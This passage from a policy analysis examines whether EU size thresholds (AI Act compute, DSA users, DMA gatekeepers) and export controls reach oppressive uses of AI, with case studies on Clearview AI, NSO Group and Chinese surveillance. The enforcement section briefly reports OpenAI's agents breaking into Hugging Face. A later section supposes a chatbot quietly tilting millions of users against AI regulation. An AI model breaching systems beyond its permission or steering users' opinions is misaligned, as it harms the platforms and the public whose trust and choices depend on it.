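In practice, developers' work on systemic risk has concentrated on catastrophes. The EU's code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission, examined the code's third draft. The draft singled out four risks, all from frontier capabilities, and put risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination on a secondary list for potential consideration. The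 AI Act's definition of systemic risk could include a developer's part in oppression, but the code gave developers little reason to look for it.

### Pressure to raise the compute threshold

The threshold of 10^25 dates from 2023, when very few models exceeded it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would do so by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which this threshold would no longer do if the forecast is right.

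France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has no such commercial interest, also supported revising it. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

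The European Commission responds that the threshold was always provisional. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it describes the number as an initial threshold for finding the most advanced models and expects the list of such models to change over time. Its *Recital 111* page adds that benchmarks should supplement the threshold. This is a reasonable defence of the law's design, but it does not explain the delay in using the power to revise the threshold.

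*Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that a regime based on training compute could lock in particular technologies and business models without reliably measuring risk, a problem that grows as developers put more computing into inference. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a way to decide which models deserve further scrutiny, not as a measure of every social harm.

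Raising the threshold to 10^26 would probably make little difference to oppression. It would free some smaller developers from costly duties, while a police force could keep using the same software.

### Enforcement of the rules on models

The European Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, impose fines, and restrict or recall the model. The Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and intends to use the stronger powers when dialogue is not enough.

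The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Responding to incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised recall in connection with specific incidents.

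Critics doubt that the EU has enough staff to enforce the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that critics were still calling enforcement slow and poorly resourced in October. A small staff is a good reason to supervise only a few models, which strengthens the case for a higher threshold.

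### Bans that apply at any size

Article 5 of the AI Act has no size threshold. It bans harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. It also bans indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use biometric data to infer a person's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* places these bans in the top layer of the Act's regulation. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

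Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, and treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city might deny someone housing because they attended protests. The Commission's original proposal in 2021 banned only scoring by or for public authorities. The final law also covers private companies, so legislators replaced a proposed rule about one kind of actor with a rule about conduct. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes how the list of banned practices grew during the negotiations, in which civil-society groups and data protection bodies played an important part.

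The most contested ban concerns live face recognition by police in public places. SAIG's *Artikel 5 verboden AI praktijken* summarises its three exceptions:

- a targeted search for missing people or victims of certain serious crimes;
- an effort to stop a terrorist attack or another specific, serious danger to people's lives or safety;
- the search for a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

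Even then, police may use the technology only if national law allows it. They also need permission from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

These rules would stop an interior ministry from checking every passer-by in the capital against the national register as an ordinary policing measure, while letting the hobbyist continue sorting family photographs. But the ministry might record the video and search it the next day, and the delay may matter little to someone identified at a demonstration. The Act treats such later searches as high-risk and permits them under conditions, which the amendments of July 2026 postponed until December 2027.

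In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance was a minor offence, with a penalty far below the four-year minimum. Civil-liberties groups argued that the system would be fast enough to count as live recognition and therefore be illegal under the AI Act. The ban on live recognition would not have applied if police had only searched photographs after the march. More than 100,000 people marched that June, by the organisers' estimate, and police later said they would not take action against participants.

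The police bans also have a geographical gap, because they do not fully bind Denmark and Ireland, which have long-standing opt-outs from parts of EU justice policy. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the rules on biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual risk assessment by law enforcement rest on the EU's power to protect personal data. Most of the other bans rest on its power over the single market.

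Penalties are another weakness. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies, so a government can largely exempt its own ministries. Most enforcement against users of AI also falls to national authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission who their main contact for this work would be, although the deadline was the previous August.

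### The exclusion for national security

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems whose only purpose is military, defence or national security. The exemption applies whoever operates the system, including a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. Even the bans in Article 5 do not apply to exempt systems. If the interior ministry's security service ran the cameras solely to protect national security, the Act would not prevent it from scanning every face.

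The word "exclusively" means that the Act covers the ordinary police's use of the same system to look for thieves. But an agency initially decides what its purpose is, and governments that persecute their opponents often describe them as threats to national security. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to challenge that description.

The main legal reason for the AI Act's exclusion is that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, which limited how far legislators could regulate intelligence agencies. The exclusion may still be broader than the treaty required. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security when they force telephone companies to hand over customers' data. The exclusion covers private operators that this reasoning might otherwise have reached.

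National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind intelligence agencies, and neither has a size threshold. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using face recognition to find and arrest a man who had protested alone and peacefully on the Moscow metro. By then Russia had left the system that enforces the court's judgments, so the ruling did little to restrain it. Separate EU export controls apply to companies that sell surveillance tools to foreign governments.

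### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The DSA regulates online services that carry other people's content. A service counts as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which was about 10% of the EU's population when the law passed. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must adjust the user threshold to keep it at 10%. No other threshold discussed so far depends on the share of the public that an actor reaches.

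A very large service must assess at least once a year whether its design or algorithms could damage fundamental rights, elections, public security, children or people's health. These rights include privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. The company must then reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Many of the law's lighter duties for platforms do not apply to small firms, unless their service is very large.

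The European Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and the games platform Roblox under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the list. The companies have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the number of very large services at 28.

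The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not mention chatbots, so the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine note that they had argued for this three years earlier. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT was then about to gain web access. OpenAI declared 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users.

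The designation therefore leaves it unclear which ChatGPT answers the DSA covers. One person might ask ChatGPT to find news about a strike, and another might ask it whether strikes are justified. The first answer would probably use web search and the second may come entirely from the model, but both could influence opinion. If the Commission supervises only the search function, OpenAI might not have to assess the second answer under the DSA.

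Even so, this is the first threshold discussed here that gives an AI company, because of its size, a clear legal duty to look for effects on fundamental rights. If ChatGPT systematically hid criticism of one government, OpenAI would have to assess and reduce that risk. The company writes its own assessment, but auditors and the Commission can challenge it.

The 45-million-user threshold depends heavily on self-reporting. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that all three designations used the companies' own figures. The messaging service Telegram declared about 41 million EU users in early 2024, just below the threshold, and the Commission began checking the figure. The Commission can request data and make its own estimate, so a company cannot exempt itself just by declaring a low number.

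Companies have also argued that the threshold covers too many services. Amazon told the EU's General Court that an online shop does not pose the same dangers as a social network. The court rejected its challenge in November 2025, holding that legislators were entitled to treat very large marketplaces as a source of systemic risk. If the concern is oppression, Amazon's argument is reasonable for propaganda, since few people get their political news from a shop, but a marketplace can still exclude sellers who have few other ways to reach customers.

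Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee argued in a 2025 report that the DSA itself helps governments suppress speech, because its vague duties to reduce risk encourage platforms to remove lawful political opinions. The Commission correctly answers that the DSA does not decide what content is illegal and that it obliges companies to protect free expression. But a company that fears a fine of 6% of its turnover may still remove more than the law requires. The Commission is also a political body, so court review of its decisions is important.

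The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, ordering the social network X to pay €120 million for misleading account verification, a poor public record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexual images of real people. An AI system can thus fall under the DSA because a very large platform includes it, even if few people would use it by itself.

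### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA is meant to protect fair competition, but its tests come closer than the others to measuring whether people can avoid a powerful company. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that businesses rely on to reach customers, and hold an "entrenched and durable" position. The law sets numerical thresholds for each of these criteria.

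| What the company must have | When the law presumes it |
|---|---|
| A significant impact | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and the same service in at least three member states |
| An important gateway to customers | At least 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
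| An entrenched and durable position | The user figures above in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all the tests must notify the Commission within two months. It can try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, but its arguments must directly address the impact, gateway role and position that define one. If they raise serious doubt, the Commission can investigate further. In February 2024 the Commission accepted such arguments for Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing. Both had enough users to meet the tests, but Bing was a minor competitor to Google.

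ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, met the financial test through its market value, but argued that this value came mainly from its business in China. The General Court rejected the argument in July 2024, on the grounds that a high worldwide value could show that a company had the resources to expand in Europe. This reasoning fits concerns about power quite well, since money earned in one country can pay for influence in another.

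The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the numerical thresholds, after a market investigation. It must review each gatekeeper's status at least every three years. These provisions reduce the harm done by a badly chosen threshold, but make the law less predictable for companies close to the threshold.

A gatekeeper must do more than publish reports. It may not combine personal data from different services without the user's consent or rank its own products above its rivals' in search results. It must let people remove preinstalled apps and move their data elsewhere. These rules protect people's ability to leave, which reduces a company's power over them.

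In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying and letting the company combine their data for advertising. In December Meta agreed to offer EU users a version with less personalised advertising. That change is some of the best evidence that a size-based law can give people back a choice, though Meta's revenue and its hold on social networking hardly declined.

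The duties also have drawbacks. Apple delayed some AI features for European iPhones in 2024, blaming the DMA's requirement to open its software to competitors, and in 2025 it called for the law's repeal. The Commission refused and said the law did not require companies to lower their privacy or security standards. Apple had a commercial reason to blame the law, so the delays are weak evidence of how much harm the rules do.

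The DMA covers ten types of "core platform service", including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. AI is not a separate type, but an AI product is covered if it fits one of the ten or if a gatekeeper builds it into a designated service, as Google does with AI answers in its search engine. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, even though neither met the usual numerical thresholds. Those businesses rent out much of the computing power that AI companies need.

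The DMA has so far helped chatbot companies more than it has burdened them. Google must share some of its search data with competing search engines. According to Search Engine Journal, a July 2026 decision allows chatbots with search functions to qualify for that data if they meet the law's definition of a search engine. The decision might help a small AI company compete with Google, but OpenAI could also qualify.

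As of early September 2026, the Commission had not designated OpenAI as a gatekeeper. OpenAI's value is far above €75 billion, and ChatGPT's search function has far more than 45 million users. But OpenAI introduced that function only in late 2024, so it could not yet have been above the user threshold for three full years. The Commission could still designate OpenAI after a market investigation. The three-year test makes sense for finding durable power, but here it exempts a service that gained users equal to more than a third of the EU's population in under two years.

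### Which measure comes closest to power over people?

Training compute is the weakest of the EU's measures for this purpose because it doesn't show how many people a model affects or whether they can avoid it. It does roughly indicate the model's abilities and what its developer could afford, which Erben and colleagues count as an advantage.

User numbers are a better measure of power over what people believe. Röttger and colleagues explain how even a mediocre model could have a large effect. A chatbot selects facts and frames arguments for each person who consults it. If it leaned slightly against AI regulation whenever the subject came up, one conversation would hardly matter, but millions might shift public opinion, even if nobody misused the model. Röttger and colleagues think such effects are less severe than the catastrophes feared from frontier models, but "almost certainly materialising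 right now". They infer this from how widely people use the models and do not measure any change in opinion, so "almost certainly" is stronger than their evidence supports.

They also propose a way to count users that would address the problem in the doorbell example, where many small owners together have a large effect. Every company that offers a model would report how many people used it each month, excluding those who tried it only once or twice. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model. An open-weight model offered by 50 small companies with 100,000 users each would have a total of five million users, some of them counted more than once. Röttger and colleagues expect that hundreds of companies would have to report, but only models with millions of users would attract further scrutiny. Most companies probably collect these figures already, so the cost should be modest.

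However, a user count does not show whether people can leave. A chatbot with 50 million users has limited power over them if they can switch to an equally good one in a minute. The DMA's test is better here because it also considers how much businesses rely on a service and how long its position has lasted. Of the three tests, it comes closest to measuring the power of a company acting alone to oppress people. Its financial thresholds add less, since a firm can earn €7.5 billion from customers who have plenty of alternatives.

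None of the three measures works for a state. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact directly with a model, not those who receive a decision that a model helped to make. They fear that counting everyone AI affects indirectly would include practically every internet user. But the people they exclude are often the least able to defend themselves.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the tax authority spent years wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanding money that many could not repay. It used a risk-scoring model to help choose whom to investigate, and Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model had treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. The model would have been far below every threshold in the three laws, because it needed very little computing power, its users were civil servants, and it had no turnover.

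A better measure for governments might be the number of people a system watches, scores or makes decisions about. This would be much narrower than counting everyone who sees something made with AI, and a ministry should know the figure. A threshold of 100,000 people would cover the Dutch tax authority and the ministry with cameras across the capital, while exempting the hobbyist and the village shop. But it would also exempt a government that used AI to persecute a minority of 20,000, which is a strong reason for the bans in Article 5 to have no size threshold.

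## Small surveillance companies and the states that buy from them

A company with a few dozen employees can enable a government to identify or spy on millions of people. This is the most serious counterexample to regulating only large actors. Two well-documented cases are Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to the police, and NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware governments have used against journalists. Neither would meet any of the revenue, AI spending or user-number tests described so far.

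### Clearview AI

Clearview copies photographs of people from public websites, including social media. Its software turns each face into a "facial vector", a list of numbers that describes the face's geometry. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. One search can reveal someone's identity, relationships, politics and religion, according to *In re* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit.

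Clearview is very small. LeadIQ, a business-data service, estimated that it had about 37 employees in May 2026. In early 2025 it had $16 million in annual recurring revenue and was not yet profitable, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. That is about 3% of California's revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer. Yet Clearview now claims to hold more than 70 billion images, over eight for every person alive.

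Clearview's customers are much larger than the company itself. By 2020 it had licensed its software to more than 600 police departments, according to Magzter's *WE HAD 10 EMPLOYEES AND 25 LAWSUITS*. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images* reports that in 2022 it had 3,100 law enforcement clients in the United States, including the FBI. In September 2025 the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

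Selling face searches to the police is not in itself oppressive. A federal judge noted that Clearview's database has helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. But in August 2026, ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* described a court filing about federal investigators who used the software to investigate protests in Minnesota. Some of the results showed the wrong people. A defendant in an American court can challenge such a match, but a protester in a country without independent courts may be unable to.

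The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under an Illinois law on biometric data that applies to private entities. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving private parties access to its database unless they complied with that law. Since then, according to the Seventh Circuit, its only customers have been government agencies and their contractors. The settlement protected people from shops and other private users, but agencies with the power to arrest people can still use the software.

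### Fines that nobody could collect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no size threshold, so European authorities could act against Clearview despite its small staff. The table combines figures from Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* and the Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

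| Country | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million in February 2022 | The regulator was still trying to notify the company in April 2025 |
| United Kingdom | £7.6 million in May 2022 | Clearview appealed |
| Greece | €20 million in July 2022 | The Greek consulate in New York could not deliver the notice |
| France | €20 million in October 2022 and €5.2 million in May 2023 | The second fine was for ignoring an earlier order |
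| Netherlands | €30.5 million in May 2024 | The regulator began examining whether directors were personally liable |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, about seven times Clearview's annual recurring revenue. The company had not paid any of them by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia. Clearview has no offices or assets in the EU for regulators to seize, and no treaty makes American courts enforce such fines. The company says the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no customers or place of business in the EU. A Greek official admitted that the authority never expected to collect the money and chose the maximum fine for its symbolic value.

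Experts told Solomon that the EU has been able to enforce its rules against Google, Amazon and Meta because those companies have a presence in Europe. This gives some support to regulating large companies, since they usually have more to lose in the countries where they operate. But where a company keeps its assets matters more than its size, and the two are only loosely related.

Regulators have therefore looked for other people to hold responsible. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties if they used Clearview. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could go to prison if it succeeds. The threat of prison does not depend on how much money the company has, although it matters much less to executives who never travel to Europe.

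Clearview has challenged only the British fine. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025. The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. One question, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, is whether Clearview's work for foreign police and security agencies takes it outside British data protection law. Privacy International told the court that only governments can claim this exemption. If Clearview won on this point, a private supplier could escape the law because its customer is a state.

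In an American class action on behalf of people in Clearview's database, a retired judge who mediated the case found that the company could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. The two sides agreed to give the class the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, which they estimated at about $52 million. Two class members objected that their compensation would depend on Clearview expanding the business they had sued over. The Seventh Circuit did not consider this a reason to reject the deal, but in July 2026 it cancelled the lower court's approval because nobody had separately represented the people who would receive the least.

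### How little computing face recognition needs

A training compute threshold would also miss companies like Clearview. A rough estimate is possible from *ArcFace* (2019), in which Deng, Guo, Xue and colleagues described a widely used way to train face-recognition models. Their 100-layer network needs about 24 billion operations to process one face image. Training takes roughly three times as many, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the network. The researchers trained it in 180,000 steps of 512 images each, or about 92 million images including repeats:

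92 million images × 72 billion operations ≈ 7 × 10^18 operations

This is about 1.5 million times smaller than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. One chip running at a full speed of 10^15 operations a second could perform that many in under two hours.

Commercial models may be larger. A public research dataset from 2021 contains 42 million face images, and training the same network on all of them 20 times would take about 6 × 10^19 operations. If a company used a hundred times as much computing, the EU threshold would still be about 1,600 times higher. Converting 70 billion photographs into facial vectors with a network of this size would take about 1.7 × 10^21 operations, but this is inference, which the thresholds don't count.

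Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A limit of 10^18 operations would cover the *ArcFace* model, but it would also cover anyone who ran a single fast chip for about 17 minutes, including many students.

Police pay Clearview mainly for its collection of photographs, not for its model, which is why the computing is cheap. An interior ministry with a national register of identity cards already has its own collection, with a name and address attached to every face.

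### NSO Group

NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything, then read messages and switch on the microphone. Pegasus is not an AI system, so it is evidence only about small suppliers of surveillance. The company's chief executive testified in 2025 that NSO and its parent company together had between 350 and 380 employees. NSO spent about $59 million on research and development in 2024, about 6% of the $1 billion threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested for AI companies.

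Although the company is small, its customers targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users over a few weeks in 2019. WhatsApp and the researchers who helped it identified more than 100 of them as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society. Someone also used Pegasus at least 226 times in 2020 and 2021 against staff of the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, according to *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026). The attacks became more frequent just before the outlet published major investigations.

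The US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, so companies need a licence to send it American technology. The department said NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and others. The listing frightened lenders and customers, and NSO, once worth about $1 billion, came under severe financial strain. American investors bought control of it in 2025, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars. NSO was still blacklisted in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

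Meta's WhatsApp also sued NSO, and in May 2025 a jury awarded it about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge found this excessive and cut it to $4 million that October (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). Compensation for WhatsApp's costs brought the total to about $4.4 million. The judge also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users, which probably threatened NSO's business more than the damages did.

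Enforcing that order has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt for new attempts to trick users into opening malicious links. A Meta investigator had found 23 accounts with technical signs that the company associated with NSO. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judge refused in October because WhatsApp had not provided enough detail. WhatsApp had held back its detection methods because it feared spyware companies would learn to avoid them. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

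The El Faro journalists had less success against NSO than Meta did. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed their case for lack of jurisdiction, and their lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute said they would appeal. The journalists had wanted the court to make NSO name the customer that spied on them, and the dismissal leaves that customer unidentified. Meta, one of the world's largest companies, acted as a check on the much smaller NSO. It could afford years of litigation and had evidence from its own servers, which gave it a much better chance than the people who were spied on.

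### Does buying surveillance AI suppress protest?

The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied whether local governments bought face recognition in response to unrest, and whether it worked. They combined almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. Local governments bought significantly more face-recognition AI, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

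The effect on later protests was harder to measure. Officials who expect unrest may buy more surveillance, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless even if it prevented many protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. If face recognition deters protesters, favourable weather should increase protests less in places that have already bought a lot of it. They found this pattern, and it remained after they accounted for differences in wealth between areas.

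In the two years after winning a government contract, the companies produced about 49% more software products, including products for commercial customers. A state that buys tools of repression can therefore help a small supplier grow.

The study acknowledges that it could not directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest. A database of news reports misses unreported protests, and a local government that invests heavily in surveillance may also be better at censorship, or may have hired more police or detained organisers at the same time. The data come from a one-party state without independent courts, so the effect might be smaller in a democracy. The data also end before language models made it cheap to read and summarise large numbers of private messages.

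Other research supports parts of this account. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) found that local governments in China arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods after their counties acquired digital surveillance systems. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. In a companion study of international trade, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest, but found no such tendency in AI imports from the United States. The imports from China coincided with a decline in the importing countries' institutions, though that does not prove the technology caused it.

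### Rules about the buyer and the use

Export law can cover such sales regardless of the seller's size. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers goods and software with both civilian and military or security uses. It lists many products that need an export licence. It also has a test for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which it defines as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems.

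An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if a national authority tells it that the item may be intended for "internal repression" or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Under EU rules on arms exports, internal repression includes torture, disappearances, arbitrary detention and other major human rights violations. This is much closer to oppression than California's definition of catastrophic risk is, and the licensing rule applies to companies of any size.

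However, the word "covert" may exclude cameras that everyone can see. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, face recognition does not automatically qualify, although software for analysing stored video might. National authorities decide whether to license exports, and they may want to help local exporters or please a foreign government. Greece acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Predator, a rival to Pegasus, to Madagascar. The regulation also applies only to exports from the EU, so it would not stop a European company from selling the same software to its own country's interior ministry.

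The United States based export restrictions more directly on the buyer's identity in October 2019, when the Commerce Department added 28 organisations to the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were the region's public security bureau and its subordinates. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Unlike chip controls on whole countries, the listings applied only to the named organisations.

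This is one of the few measures here that deliberately covers both a repressive agency and its suppliers, but it controls only their access to American technology. Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to more than 92 billion yuan in 2024, because it had a huge home market and could get many parts elsewhere. Being listed did more damage to NSO, which relied on foreign lenders and customers. Trade restrictions seem to work best against companies that depend on the country imposing them.

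### Is the customer the large actor?

People who favour scale-based rules have a good reply to these examples, which is that the oppressor, if there is one, is the government that buys the tool. Clearview cannot arrest anyone, and NSO does not govern El Salvador. On this view, size still matters, but legislators have measured the supplier instead of the buyer.

The reply is convincing about where the power lies. But applying the existing thresholds to governments would not work, because surveillance is cheap for a state. ICE's $9.2 million contract was less than 0.1% of an annual budget of roughly $10 billion. An agency could buy dozens of such products without approaching a $1 billion spending threshold. ICE does have access to dozens of surveillance tools, according to a leaked document discussed in Cushing and Masnick's *Clearview stories*. A rule for public bodies would have to take into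 account all of an agency's tools together, along with its powers to detain, deport or punish people.

Small public bodies also pose a difficulty for size thresholds. Clearview's 3,100 clients in 2022 included hundreds of local agencies. A police department with ten officers can now search billions of photographs, something only a national agency could once have hoped to do. If the law exempted small departments, thousands of them could use the system without supervision.

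Supporters of size thresholds could avoid this problem by using the test suggested earlier for government systems, a threshold of 100,000 people watched or scored. It would apply to Clearview and to any agency, however small, that searched Clearview's whole database. The test is still based on scale, but it doesn't assume that a small company is harmless. It would not work for Pegasus, because a government can do great damage by spying on 20 journalists.

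### When a state builds its own tools

Rules about suppliers are of little use if there is no independent supplier. In Xinjiang, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras and officers' phones and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its mobile app in 2019 and found that it treated lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or rarely talking to neighbours, as suspicious. A subsidiary of a state-owned company had developed the app, so a European export authority had nothing to license and a law for private AI companies would not have applied.

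Democracies also have their own surveillance systems. US immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces, including those of American protesters. The app draws on government databases, which would remain if Clearview closed. They hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

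Even rules written for government buyers can fail to cover tools that governments build themselves. In 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies not to use commercial spyware that endangered national security or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights. The order covered products that companies sold, so it did not stop an intelligence agency from writing a similar program itself. Building spyware like Pegasus takes rare skills, which limits how many states can do it. Face recognition is much easier to build because the methods are public and training a model costs very little.

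A ban on conduct applies whether a government buys its surveillance software or writes it. The EU's restrictions on live face recognition by police work this way, although they do not cover systems used only for national security. The EU directive that governs most police work in place of the GDPR also applies to software a police force writes itself. Both laws depend on courts that can make a government comply.

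Buying from outside suppliers also leaves evidence. The public knows about Clearview's customers and NSO's targets partly through contracts, investors, lawsuits and a technology company that noticed attacks on its servers. NSO has said it cut off some customers for misusing Pegasus. A ministry that builds its own system has no supplier to cut it off, and it may be able to classify the records.

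## Limits set for whole countries: chip export rules and proposed treaties

A government that writes its own surveillance software still needs computer chips, and very few countries can make the most advanced ones. The countries that control the supply can therefore put pressure on a government that its own courts cannot restrain, by refusing to sell it chips or limiting how many it buys. Several proposed treaties would go further by capping the computing power that anyone in a member country could use to train one AI model.

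Limits on whole countries are common in arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. But while only governments have a use for battleships, hospitals, universities, newspapers and opposition parties all use AI, so a limit on a country's chips affects the people its government oppresses as well as the government.

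### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* gives the approximate size of each tier.

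| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom | Largely free |
| Most other countries | About 120, including India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland | A quota for each country |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | None |

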